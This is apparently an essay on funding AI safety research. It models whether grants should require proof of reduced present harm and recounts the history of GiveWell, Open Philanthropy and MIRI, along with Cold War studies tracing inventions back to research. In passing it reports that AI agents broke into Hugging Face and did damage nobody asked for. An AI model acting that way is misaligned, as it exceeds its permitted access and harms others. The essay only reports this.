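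The test works only because good proposals pass twice as often as bad ones. If both groups passed at a rate of 22 per cent, the funder would still reject 78 proposals, but on average only 2.2 of the remaining 22 would succeed, the same as if the funder had chosen 22 at random. The test would do worse than chance if the good proposals were mostly theoretical and only 10 per cent of them could show a reduction in harm. One good proposal would then pass along with 18 bad ones, whereas 19 random grants would produce 1.9 successes on average.

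Random choice is also a weak comparison, because funders already employ people to read proposals. If those readers can pick 22 proposals that include 4 good ones, replacing the readers with the test gains nothing. To be useful, the test would have to provide information the readers had missed.

Testing may cost money too, if the funder has to pay for pilot studies. If a pilot costs a tenth of a grant, each proposal costs the funder an average of 0.32 grants: 0.1 for the pilot and 0.22 for the chance that it passes and gets funded. A budget of 22 grants then covers about 69 proposals. Since 4 in every 100 proposals both pass and succeed, the funder can expect 2.75 successes, compared with 4 if testing were free. Once a pilot costs 18 per cent of a grant, the requirement has no advantage over random choice.

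### Adding time

Suppose the average wait for the danger is ten years, and the chance that it arrives in the next year is the same however long people have already waited. The wait is then exponentially distributed, so the probability that the danger has not arrived after t years is e^(−t/10), where e is about 2.718. Research that takes five years is ready in time with probability e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. If the researchers first spend three years passing the test, they need eight years, and the probability falls to e^(−0.8), or about 0.45.

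For the funder with 22 grants, the test is still worth the delay. It gives 4 × 0.45, or 1.8 successes in time, against 2.2 × 0.61, or 1.3, from random choice without a delay. The advantage disappears when 4 × e^(−d/10) = 2.2, where d is the delay in years. The five years of work affect both sides equally, so they drop out. Then e^(−d/10) = 0.55, and d is about 6 years.

The break-even delay is always about 60 per cent of the average wait. A funder who expects the danger in five years on average should accept a delay of at most three years, while one who expects it in thirty could accept up to eighteen. Two funders who agree about how well the test sorts proposals can therefore still disagree about whether to use it, because they expect the danger at different times.

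These figures assume that the three years of testing do nothing to speed up the later work, which may overstate the delay. Researchers may learn something useful from working on a present harm, and their tools may improve. If this cut the later work from five years to three, the delay would be only one year. The calculation also counts a late success as worthless, though a late remedy could still limit a danger that develops gradually. But it leaves out delays to other research that depends on the project, which could be the larger loss if the project is foundational.

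### How researchers respond to the test

So far the proposals have stayed the same whatever the funder asks for. In practice, researchers who know about the test will change what they propose and how they spend their time.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. It begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while opponents thought they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and students' speaking and writing to drill the basic skills in the tests.

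Their proof that a fixed wage can be best uses the example of a contractor renovating a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail or helpful advice. The model assumes that an hour spent on the measured or the unmeasured part of the job is equally tiring, and that the contractor will happily work some amount, say 40 hours a week, without a bonus. It also assumes that the job is worthless if the unmeasured part gets no attention.

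On a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't care how the 40 hours are divided and will follow the owner's wishes. If the owner adds even a small bonus for finishing on time, an hour spent on speed always earns more than an hour spent on care. The contractor then spends all 40 hours on speed, and the job becomes worthless. The best bonus is therefore zero, even for a contractor who doesn't mind financial risk.

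A results requirement similarly rewards measured reductions in harm but not understanding. A researcher who wants to study how training shapes a model's goals might spend two years reducing a chatbot's offensive answers instead, because that gives them a measurable result for the funding application. The effect would be weaker than in the proof, since researchers care about their subject and won't drop it completely for a small advantage.

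The conclusion can also change if the two kinds of work help each other. In a more general version of the model, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the best bonus is larger when effort on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier. This is the most useful result for supporters of the requirement, who could argue that contact with real failures improves foundational research. That is plausible for interpretability, where the same tools might explain present and future failures, but less so for proofs about idealised debates.

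The paper also suggests separating the tasks, so that one worker does whatever is easy to measure and is paid by results, while another does the rest for something closer to a fixed wage. A funder that sets aside a fixed share of its budget for present harms could do the same by tying that money to measured reductions and judging long-term research in other ways.

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) considers how to pay someone to try a new approach that will probably fail. The model has a familiar method and a new one, and each period of work ends in success or failure. In the paper's numerical example, the familiar method succeeds half the time. The new method's success rate is unknown, but the best estimate is 30 per cent at first, rising to 70 per cent after a success and falling to 13 per cent after a failure.

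Trying the new method once lowers expected successes by 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.3. The method has a 30 per cent chance of working, and if it works, the researcher gains 0.2 in every later period by continuing with it. If it fails, the researcher goes back to the familiar method and loses nothing more. The average gain is 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06 per later period, so a researcher who settles on a method after one try needs four later periods to make up the initial loss. A funder who looks only one or two periods ahead would be right to prefer the familiar method.

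If the funder wants the researcher to explore but cannot see which method the researcher is using, a reward for success in the first period encourages the familiar method, which is more likely to succeed early. Manso proves that, in a two-period model, the cheapest contract that produces exploration pays nothing for an early success. It pays for two successes in a row and for a success that follows a failure.

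If the new method is burdensome enough for the researcher, the contract in this example also pays for early failure. A researcher's first attempt fails 70 per cent of the time with the new method and 50 per cent with the familiar one, so an early failure is some evidence that the researcher explored. Two successes in a row are not evidence of exploring, because they happen 21 per cent of the time with the new method and 25 per cent with the familiar one. Paying only for failure would tempt researchers to do nothing, so the contract must also reward later success.

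In this model, threatening to end funding after a failure discourages idleness but also pushes grantees towards methods that are unlikely to fail. A funder mainly worried about idle grantees should therefore be more willing to do this than one mainly worried about overly cautious grantees.

A strict precondition is close to the opposite of Manso's contract, because it rewards early success and denies funding after early failure. But the theory does not justify endless patience. It requires a later success that the funder can see and reward, and prompt feedback so the researcher can drop a bad approach. If the danger is twenty years away, the funder may never see such a success. The funder could pay for an intermediate result, such as a control experiment on a current model, but would again risk researchers neglecting whatever the experiment does not measure.

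Ederer and Manso (2011), in *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory in a laboratory, where participants ran a simulated lemonade stand. According to Chief Learning Officer's *Pay For Performance*, participants whose contract tolerated early failure and rewarded later success ended with the best location 80 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for those on a fixed wage and 40 per cent for those on ordinary pay for performance. A lemonade stand gives fast, clear feedback, so the experiment is weak evidence about research whose value may stay unknown for years. Manso and two colleagues have also tested the theory on grants to life scientists.

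### When safety research should receive computing power

Economists have also modelled the timing of safety research directly. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers an AI laboratory that divides its computing power among safety research, research that makes its models more capable, and customers. Gan asks whether, if customers can give up only a limited amount of computing power, the laboratory should use it for safety research early or late.

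The model covers the 18 months from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at almost everything. The laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. The laboratory usually devotes 50 per cent of it to capability research, 5 per cent to safety and 45 per cent to customers. If it keeps to this division, the probability of irreversibly losing control of AI is 75 per cent, a judgement taken from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan also tries 25 per cent.

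The model represents risk as a hazard, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it has not happened already. In the delay calculation above, the hazard was a constant 0.1 a year. Here it tends to grow as models become more capable, while safety knowledge reduces all later hazard by the same proportion. A total hazard of H over time gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so 75 per cent corresponds to a total of about 1.39. To set the rate at which research produces knowledge, Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability from 75 to 40 per cent. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half has diminishing returns.

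In the main comparison, customers give up 11.5 per cent of the value of their services over the 18 months, and capability research continues at full speed.

| How the laboratory uses the extra computing power | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No extra safety research | 75% |
| Safety gets a constant 14.8 per cent of all computing power | 57.7% |
| Safety gets more than a third at the start, falling to 5 per cent by the halfway point in capability | 51.0% |

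Better timing alone therefore lowers the probability by almost 7 percentage points, at no extra cost to customers. When the starting probability is 25 per cent, the early schedule lowers it to about 14 per cent. In both cases, the early schedule roughly halves the total hazard.

Spending early works better partly because early knowledge protects against all the danger still to come. Customers also lose less early on, when there are fewer chips and the models running on them are weaker. This second reason relies on the model's doubtful assumption that learning depends on safety's share of the computing power and not on the amount. Five per cent at the end is eight times as much computing power as five per cent at the start, yet it produces no more knowledge per month. Gan notes that if the part of learning that uses computing power grew with the square root of the total, growth in computing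 power would no longer favour spending early.

Waiting can also be better if safety research becomes more productive fast enough. The early schedule would reverse only if productivity grew by more than 5.5 per cent a month, and the threshold could be much higher. This is a more precise version of the complaint that nobody can usefully study systems that do not exist. If researchers can learn little now but far more once those systems are close, some of the research should wait. A results requirement would be a poor way to time the delay, because progress on biased hiring software does not show when that research should begin.

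The benefit of safety research also depends heavily on how productive it is. With a constant safety share of 14.5 per cent, total hazard falls by about 37 per cent in the baseline, but by only about 12 per cent if safety research is a quarter as productive. Gan tests the worry that safety research speeds up AI development. When a unit of safety computing power does a fifth as much for capability as a unit of capability research, the probability of catastrophe under the same rule rises only from 58.1 to 58.7 per cent. This result is reassuring about modest side effects, but not about safety work that contributes mainly to capability.

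The model applies only loosely to grants. It includes no existing harms and no bad proposals, since it assumes that all safety work adds to knowledge. Its early months also come after AI has automated software engineering, which may be later than much of the work philanthropists are funding now. The model supports starting before the danger peaks, provided the research works, but a funder can't use it to identify which research works.

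### The missing numbers

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, points out that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. Publication counts and benchmark scores would not settle this, because nobody knows how to convert them into a lower chance of catastrophe. The same gap makes it hard for the funder in the sorting example to decide whether a success is worth more than 13 grants. The average wait for the danger comes from forecasts, which differ by decades.

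Funders could track how grantees spend their time under different conditions to learn more about whether work on present harms helps or displaces foundational research. They could also try to estimate the two pass rates, although these would depend partly on whether an affordable pilot can detect a reduction in harm.

Estimating the pass rates would require knowing what happened to rejected proposals as well as funded ones. A funder that strictly enforced the requirement would never find out how many good projects it had turned away, unless someone else paid for them. It could estimate the number by funding a random sample of rejected proposals. In the example, 6 of the 78 rejected proposals are good, so 13 such grants would produce one success on average, and about a third of the time they would produce none. The funder might also have to wait many years to recognise a success.

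## GiveWell and the Singularity Institute

GiveWell publicly explained why it turned down the Singularity Institute, but later funded it. The Institute also published a frank assessment of its own work. Funders seldom explain rejections in public, and this combination of events is even rarer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such AI safe, according to its own history (MIRI, 2024). From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built a community of people interested in these questions. It took the name MIRI in 2013.

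### What Karnofsky asked for

GiveWell looked for charities whose work was proven, cost-effective and ready to grow, and the Singularity Institute did not meet these criteria. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, nevertheless wrote in its *Singularity Summit* (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. In the comments, he added that projects with tangible results in the short or medium term were more accountable and more likely to succeed.

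In May 2011 Karnofsky discussed the institute by phone with one of its supporters, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) is a paraphrased transcript that both men edited. Karnofsky asked whether the institute had produced papers or tools that would help make AI safe. Tallinn thought its main contribution so far was pointing out the problem. He also hoped for tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut a system down if it behaved in ways its developers did not expect. Working on such things so early seemed to Karnofsky like trying to design Facebook before anyone was using the internet.

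Karnofsky argued that if the institute understood AI unusually well, it should be able to produce harmless innovations that people would buy, such as speech recognition or translation software. This would test its expertise, bring in money and prestige, and give the staff a hard challenge to hold themselves to. Tallinn, who put the probability of dying in an AI disaster in double digits, said that asking for commercial by-products was like having a terminal disease and requiring that the cure also be useful for something else.

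The comparison overlooks that Karnofsky wanted the products to help him evaluate the institute's staff, which he said on the call he was struggling to find a way to do. A dying patient has no interest in a research team's by-products for their own sake, but does need some way to tell a good team from a bad one.

A year later, Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. Part of the essay disputes the institute's theory. Karnofsky thought that an AI built to pursue a "Friendly" goal, meaning one that matches what humans want, would turn out disastrously more than 90 per cent of the time, even if 100 experts had checked the safety argument. Nobody would have tested the design, he argued, and "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops". He also expected AI to work as a tool rather than an agent,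 as Google Maps does when it displays the best route and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. He complained that the institute had never properly explained why a powerful AI could not work the same way.

The rest of the essay is about the organisation. Under the heading "Resistance to feedback loops", Karnofsky wrote that it had passed up chances to test itself and had no clear measures of success beyond tasks such as designing a new website and publishing more papers. Few impressive people endorsed its views, and he suspected that even its best-known supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, disagreed with them. A thief had also taken $118,803 from the institute in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He suggested that the institute could get tougher feedback by seeking better endorsements and by producing benign innovations, preferably commercial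 ones, that outsiders would recognise as achievements. He rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation, and noted that the institute's leaders did too.

Karnofsky was asking for proof of competence, not proof of reduced harm. A popular translation program would have largely satisfied him, even though it wouldn't have protected anyone from AI. He also applied his standard to one organisation, not to the whole field. In the same essay, he called reducing the risk of global catastrophe a promising cause and advised donors who cared about it to set money aside for other groups. Anyone who cites the essay as a precedent for the results requirement has to add the premise that skill at reducing present harms is a good sign of skill at preventing later ones.

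### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director in November 2011, read a draft and conceded that most of the complaints were either correct, especially those about the organisation's management, or mistaken but never clearly answered in writing. He listed recent reforms, including a strategic plan, monthly progress reports, a working donor database, and three or four people who regularly checked the bank accounts. He admitted that many of these came straight from a beginner's guide to running nonprofits.

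The list started an argument between Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky about whether money or results should come first. Yudkowsky pointed out that the improvements could not have happened if every donor had waited to see them before giving. Muehlhauser replied that most of them had cost very little and that money had not been the obstacle. Yudkowsky answered that hiring Muehlhauser and the others who made them had cost money. Muehlhauser was probably right about the database, but Yudkowsky had found a general problem with preconditions, since a funder who pays only after seeing results depends on someone else to pay for them.

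Muehlhauser thought commercial products would distract the institute from its mission. He agreed that it should look for quick feedback where it could, but said this was hard for people making forecasts thirty years ahead. He also mentioned that the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford with similar concerns, had many peer-reviewed publications and some major awards. That example supports Karnofsky's position more than Muehlhauser's, because it suggests that speculative researchers could win outside recognition.

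The institute made the stronger argument about tools and agents. Muehlhauser wrote that developers would have a reason to build agents because agents would be more powerful. He added that even if six careful teams built tools, a seventh could still build an agent. Companies have since built many agents, including those that broke into Hugging Face.

Karnofsky responded that groups with broader missions should meet a higher standard. A group with a narrow task can promise particular results by particular dates, and donors can see whether it delivers. If a group says only that it is working to reduce the risks of AI, donors have little to check and need far more confidence in its people. The rule is sensible for speculative research in general, and a funder could apply it without considering present harms.

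### Why he changed his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was running the Open Philanthropy Project, now called Coefficient Giving. That September, Open Philanthropy published his *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*.

He had assumed that every important topic has experts, and that if AI researchers did not endorse the institute's ideas, they probably had strong objections they had not bothered to write down. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and began meeting people who worked in AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have a particular reason to dismiss it.

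In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made arguments close to the institute's. Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore the book or attack it. Instead it won a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that giving AI systems the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and saw no AI researcher make the argument he had made about tools. After a conference in early 2015 he concluded that his hidden experts did not exist. No established field covered the risks of advanced AI, so he could infer little from the lack of expert support about whether the arguments were sound.

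Karnofsky had asked for impressive endorsements but dropped the demand just as some were arriving, although they were for the ideas rather than the institute. Someone who still applied the 2012 standard could also have become more interested in the cause by 2015. The bigger change was that he planned to start investigating the next strange-sounding idea sooner, without waiting for recognised experts to approve of it.

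Karnofsky changed his mind about feedback loops because of historical examples. His staff had looked through 100 claimed philanthropic successes, and he was surprised by how many seemed impressive, had involved little trial and error, and ended up close to the original plan. He also read about institutions such as Bell Labs that had produced great value with little competition or accountability, and thinkers such as Jeremy Bentham who had used fairly simple reasoning to reach conclusions far ahead of their time. This evidence is weak. Karnofsky admitted that he had not kept good records, and histories of progress are less likely to include people who reasoned their way to something false. He doubted that this bias explained everything, but he did not count the failures.

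He still thought that feedback loops were powerful, that funders should be more careful with projects that lack them, and that many people worried about AI gave them too little weight. He thought it reasonable for donors without time to investigate to stick with GiveWell's recommended charities. He described his reasons for changing his mind as "far from conclusive". He mentioned that he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, a colleague with close ties to the people whose ideas he had come to accept, but he considered his social circle a minor influence, which outsiders can't verify.

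### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy had already published a policy that went with these views, called hits-based giving, in April 2016. Under this policy, a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes, and may support work that is more than 90 per cent likely to fail. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* still compares a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths with one of the same size that has a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 and would otherwise achieve nothing. The funder considers the two equally promising because the expected number of deaths prevented is the same.

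This policy is incompatible with a strict results requirement. Karnofsky opposed any principle that would systematically discourage the biggest successes, including requiring strong evidence before funding something. Good evidence takes time and money to produce, so an idea supported by it has usually attracted other funders already. He wanted staff to rely on deep knowledge of a field, look for the best arguments against a grant, and consider the worst damage it could do. He accepted that this might leave the funder surrounded by people who agreed with one another, but thought that avoiding the risk entirely would mean missing too many good grants.

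The policy is also hard to test. If each grant has a 10 per cent chance of success and the outcomes are independent, a funder who makes ten grants has a 35 per cent chance of no successes. It takes 22 grants to bring that chance below 10 per cent. The funder also has to decide what counts as a success, preferably before knowing how the grants turned out. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (December 2016), Peter Wildeford proposed a study to count the successes and offered $1,500 to whoever carried it out. The remark by Coefficient's current chief executive that its early AI bets have aged well cannot replace such a count.

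### What MIRI did with the money

By now MIRI had turned to technical research. Its main programme, Agent Foundations, used mathematics to study idealised reasoners. One question was how a system should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it does not have time to prove.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers and eight outside academics review some of MIRI's best recent papers, while a staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the programme. With one clear exception, the reviewers found the work difficult but unimpressive. The advisers estimated that a bright, unsupervised graduate student might have produced all of it in one to three years. They also agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to AI capable of transforming society within 20 years.

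Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway, a third of the annual sum it had considered. It thought its own assessment might be wrong, since few people were qualified to judge the work, and it wanted to recognise MIRI for describing the alignment problem in depth when hardly anyone else was. Karnofsky's organisation still set conditions, but it now applied them after the first payment. It said that to renew the grant after two years, it would probably need a stronger case for the research, impressive results from a newer programme, or some other new benefit.

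MIRI had predicted before the reviews that they would probably be unfavourable whether or not it had made progress. If so, the bad reviews were weak evidence against the work, but Open Philanthropy could not find a better way to judge it. MIRI (2016) replied that two of the papers had led directly to logical induction, a more important result on the question about probabilities.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Karnofsky had asked for this kind of expert endorsement in 2012. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions. The grant was more than seven times the size of the previous one, although it covered three years instead of one. Open Philanthropy later added about $2.65 million over two years,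 bringing the total for the three awards to $6.9 million. According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020, some of which may have come from the earlier awards.

In 2017 MIRI also began a new line of research, most of it secret. It hoped to find an alternative to the usual machine learning methods that would produce AI people could align. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed". MIRI gave it up partly because progress was slow, and Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Secrecy had made it hard for outsiders to help answer that question. MIRI had improved in one respect, because Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that it had never announced that it was falling short and explained what it would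 change, and it was now doing so.

In January 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities. It wrote that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI described itself as more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI research. One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, dissented, arguing that research was what MIRI did best. By December MIRI considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend the most advanced AI research. Someone who thinks alignment is easier than MIRI does might judge the field's progress less harshly, but would have little reason to think better of a project that its own leaders had abandoned.

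### The wider field

MIRI received only a few per cent of Open Philanthropy's spending on technical AI safety. According to a dataset published in July 2026, this spending was $1.2 million in 2015, $81.7 million in 2021 and about $305 million in total by the end of 2024.

One of the first grants went to a research competition run by the Future of Life Institute. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, the competition's $6 million would not have covered all the promising proposals. Open Philanthropy then gave $5.6 million to a new centre under Russell at Berkeley in 2016, $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and about $25 million to Redwood Research between 2021 and 2023. Anyone assessing the results could count Redwood's work on AI control, but would also have to decide how much of OpenAI's later conduct, good and bad, to attribute to the 2017 grant. Commercial products now also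 use methods from the wider field.

These recipients would have fared quite differently under Karnofsky's test of competence than under a results requirement. Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, would have passed the competence test easily, but he had not shown that he could reduce a harm AI was already causing. Redwood was new in 2021 and would have struggled to meet either standard.

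The dataset lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as grants, publications and the founding of organisations, and compares grants with the number of papers published in each research direction. Neither grants nor papers consistently came first. Redwood received large grants before papers on AI control became common, and governance spending also rose before publications did, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. Tests of dangerous capabilities had almost no dedicated grants on record before 2024, although specialist groups already existed, and then received about $97 million in two years, mostly from governments. In interpretability, the yearly number of papers grew from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025 with only about $1 million in recorded grants. By the dataset's measure, that is 37 times as many papers as would be expected from the funding.

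These comparisons are fragile. The grant figure for interpretability excludes what AI companies spend on their own researchers and a $50 million investment in the start-up Goodfire, which alone would eliminate the gap. The paper counts come from keyword searches, which miss work that uses other terms and include some work unrelated to safety. The event counts depend on what the compiler happened to record. Work on foundations and strategy appears to fall from 67 per cent of events in 2005–2013 to 6 per cent in 2024–2026, but the first figure is based on only nine events.

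Even perfect counts would show only what people funded and wrote about. Agent Foundations may have faded because funders moved away from work that had not produced results, or simply because fashions changed once large neural networks became dominant in AI. The dataset does not measure harm, so it cannot show that the directions that grew were the ones that worked.

### Was either position right?

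Karnofsky's 2012 judgement of MIRI's technical research has held up better than his organisation's later decision to fund it. He wrote that the institute's theory would most likely prove irrelevant, and MIRI itself eventually gave up on its largest research project. One failed grant does not refute hits-based giving, because a funder using that approach might expect nine in ten to fail. His 2016 view of the cause's importance looks better than his hesitation in 2012, because AI has advanced quickly and AI agents have begun to do serious damage that nobody asked for. But even if he was right about the danger, the research he funded may have done nothing to reduce it.

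The test he proposed in 2011 might also have helped the institute. Deep learning soon transformed speech recognition and translation. Staff who had tried to compete in either field would probably have had to learn it, and one of Open Philanthropy's main reservations about MIRI in 2016 was its lack of hands-on experience with machine learning. But they might also have ended up running another company that made AI more capable.

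MIRI's largest effect may have been on its funder. Open Philanthropy wrote that its early conversations with MIRI had contributed to its decision to investigate AI risks. If MIRI deserves credit for even a small part of the spending that followed, its influence far exceeds anything the reviewers could have found in its papers. But the people who count this as a success are the ones MIRI persuaded, and some of them have since acquired other ties to the industry. Dario Amodei, who joined the 2011 call as a sceptic and later reviewed MIRI's papers, now runs Anthropic. Karnofsky went to work there in 2025, according to the *Holden Karnofsky* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. An assessment by someone with no stake in the answer would be more useful than either man's opinion.

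The case shows that a funder can stop demanding proof in advance and still review the work, pay in stages and publish its doubts. But one case cannot settle how other funders should choose. It also cannot show how well a requirement to reduce existing harms would have worked, because nobody ever asked the institute to meet one.

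## Histories of how research led to practical results

Karnofsky stopped asking for results in advance partly because of the history of research, although he had not counted the failures. By then, research funders had been arguing over this kind of history for seventy years. They wanted to know how much money to give to science with no practical goal, and several paid for studies that traced successful inventions back to their sources. People who say that AI safety researchers need general understanding before they can develop remedies are taking one side in that argument.

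### Bush's case for basic research

Vannevar Bush, an engineer, directed American military research during the Second World War. In July 1945 he gave President Truman a report, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, asking for federal money for basic research in peacetime. He defined basic research as work done "without thought of practical ends", and thought of the knowledge it produced as a kind of capital that later practical work would draw on. He also warned that when people press for immediate results, applied research drives out basic research unless policy protects it. Congress created the National Science Foundation to fund research in 1950.

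Others condensed Bush's argument into a sequence, now known as the linear model, in which basic research leads to applied research, then to development, then to a product. Bush never laid it out so rigidly. Nobody disputes that some inventions draw on earlier basic research, but the model justifies paying for foundational research before anyone has a remedy only if remedies usually depend on such research and people working directly on the remedy would not have learned what they needed on their own.

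The history of the atomic bomb supports both research without a practical goal and research directed at one. Two chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in 1938 with no weapon in mind, and without that discovery there would have been no atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project then did a great deal of new science in under four years because it had the very specific goal of building the bomb.

### Project Hindsight

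The US Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1946 and the early 1960s and wanted to know what the spending had produced. In Project Hindsight, teams of military and civilian specialists examined 20 weapon systems and other major equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, sea mines, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. They looked for technology that each system's predecessor had lacked. They asked the engineers who had used it where they got the idea, interviewed that source, and so on back to the originator.

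They counted "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that tested it. In one, over six months from October 1957, researchers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory worked out how to calculate a satellite's orbit from the changing pitch of its radio signal during a single pass. This work led to the navy's navigation satellites. The physicists had first tuned in to Sputnik out of curiosity, which shows how hard it can be to say whether research had a practical aim.

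The teams documented 710 events. In their 1967 *Science* article, *Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson classed 91 per cent of these as technology and 9 per cent as science. A recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95 per cent of the events. Undirected science, meaning research done to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem, accounted for 0.3 per cent, or about two events.

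The early results suited politicians who wanted more for their money. President Johnson said in 1966 that a great deal of basic research had been done and it was time "to zero in on the targets". Grant, Green and Mason write in *From Bedside to Bench* (2003) that research commissioned for a stated purpose then became fashionable in the United States.

The final report, *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), is much more cautious than its reputation suggests. The teams had traced only work done after 1945, and the report accepts that they could draw no valid conclusion about the long-term value of undirected research. If they had counted every use of Newton's laws or Maxwell's equations, those uses would have far outnumbered the recent events. Basic research had also trained the people who made the weapons and supplied many of the instruments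 they used.

Two less famous findings matter more to a results requirement than the 0.3 per cent figure. For the Lance missile, about 41 per cent of the events happened after engineers had begun developing the weapon, although officials had been assured that the necessary knowledge already existed. For the second Minuteman missile, the figure was 60 per cent. People often did not discover gaps in their knowledge until they tried to build something, which supports critics who want safety researchers to work on real systems.

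The other finding is evidence against strict funding conditions. Some of the most useful scientific work came from researchers whose peers thought their approach was wrong, and who had to leave and find funding elsewhere. In at least four cases, the rejected idea became the dominant technology. According to the report, these technologies would probably not have become available if funders had insisted on reasonable evidence of cost-effectiveness. The report recommends that every field have several sources of funding.

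### TRACES

The National Science Foundation funded basic research, so it had an obvious interest in a second opinion. It commissioned a Chicago research institute to trace the origins of five civilian innovations: the video recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ceramics called ferrites, and matrix isolation, a way to trap reactive molecules in frozen gas for study. The study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), is usually known as TRACES.

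The researchers set no limit on how far back they looked. They classed about 70 per cent of the events they found as non-mission research, done for the sake of knowledge without special regard for any application. They concluded that all five innovations had originated in such research. About 70 per cent of the non-mission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation appeared, compared with 38 per cent of the events in mission-oriented research, which was done with a specific application in mind.

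### Comroe and Dripps

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical researchers, worried that health funders would apply lessons from missile development to medicine. They asked about 40 physicians to list the most important recent advances in treating the heart and lungs, and another 40 to 50 specialists to vote on the list. The top ten included open-heart surgery, drugs for high blood pressure and the prevention of polio. Comroe and Dripps worked with well over a hundred consultants to identify 137 bodies of knowledge that these advances had required. Heart surgery, for example, had required blood typing and anticoagulants. They then looked for the articles that had contributed most.

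Comroe and Dripps's 1977 report identified 663 essential articles out of more than 6,000 examined. According to the National Academies' *The National Interest in the Support of Basic Research*, over 40 per cent of these articles came from research whose goals were unrelated to the later advance. Comroe and Dripps also found that 57 per cent of the 111 discoveries they studied took more than 20 years to reach patients. In a 1976 article based on 529 of the papers, they classed 62 per cent as basic research. Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003) reported that funders often cited that figure.

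Grant and his co-authors tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies but gave up because they could not find a consistent rule for what counted as essential. For example, doctors had known that giving steroids to women at risk of premature labour helped the baby's lungs to mature, but the treatment spread only after researchers combined the results of several trials. The statistical method for combining trials was therefore arguably essential too, and by that reasoning the list of sources has no natural end. Grant and his co-authors concluded that the original study, as reported, was "not repeatable, reliable or valid".

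They then tried a more mechanical method. They took recent papers on five advances in newborn care, collected the earlier papers that these cited most often, and repeated the process until they had four generations of papers. Between 2 and 21 per cent of the research was basic, depending on the advance. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from these figures. The papers they traced went back only about 17 years, so the method would have missed most discoveries that took as long to find a use as those Comroe and Dripps described.

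The Hindsight teams' results were somewhat more repeatable. Two of the teams separately studied the same torpedo. One found almost 40 per cent more events than the other, and its list included about 90 per cent of the events the other team found. Engineers can agree more easily on which parts of a torpedo are new than doctors can on everything a heart operation depends on.

### Why the studies disagree

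| | Project Hindsight | TRACES | Comroe and Dripps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they traced | 20 weapons and other military systems | 5 civilian innovations | 10 advances in heart and lung medicine |
| How far back | To 1945 | No limit | No fixed limit |
| What they counted | New ideas that somebody tested | Key research events | Essential articles |
| Main result | 0.3 per cent undirected science | About 70 per cent non-mission research | Over 40 per cent with unrelated aims |
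| Who wanted the answer | A department that buys weapons | An agency that funds basic research | Medical researchers |

Hindsight's 20-year limit does not seem to fully explain why it found so much less non-mission research than TRACES did. The limit is the usual explanation, and the National Academies criticise it, pointing out that the basic physics behind the weapons was probably much older than 20 years. But suppose TRACES had also ignored everything more than 20 years before each innovation. Out of every 100 events, 70 were non-mission research, and 49 of those would disappear, leaving 21. Even if all 30 of the other events stayed in, non-mission research would make up 21 of the remaining 51, or 41 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent in Hindsight.

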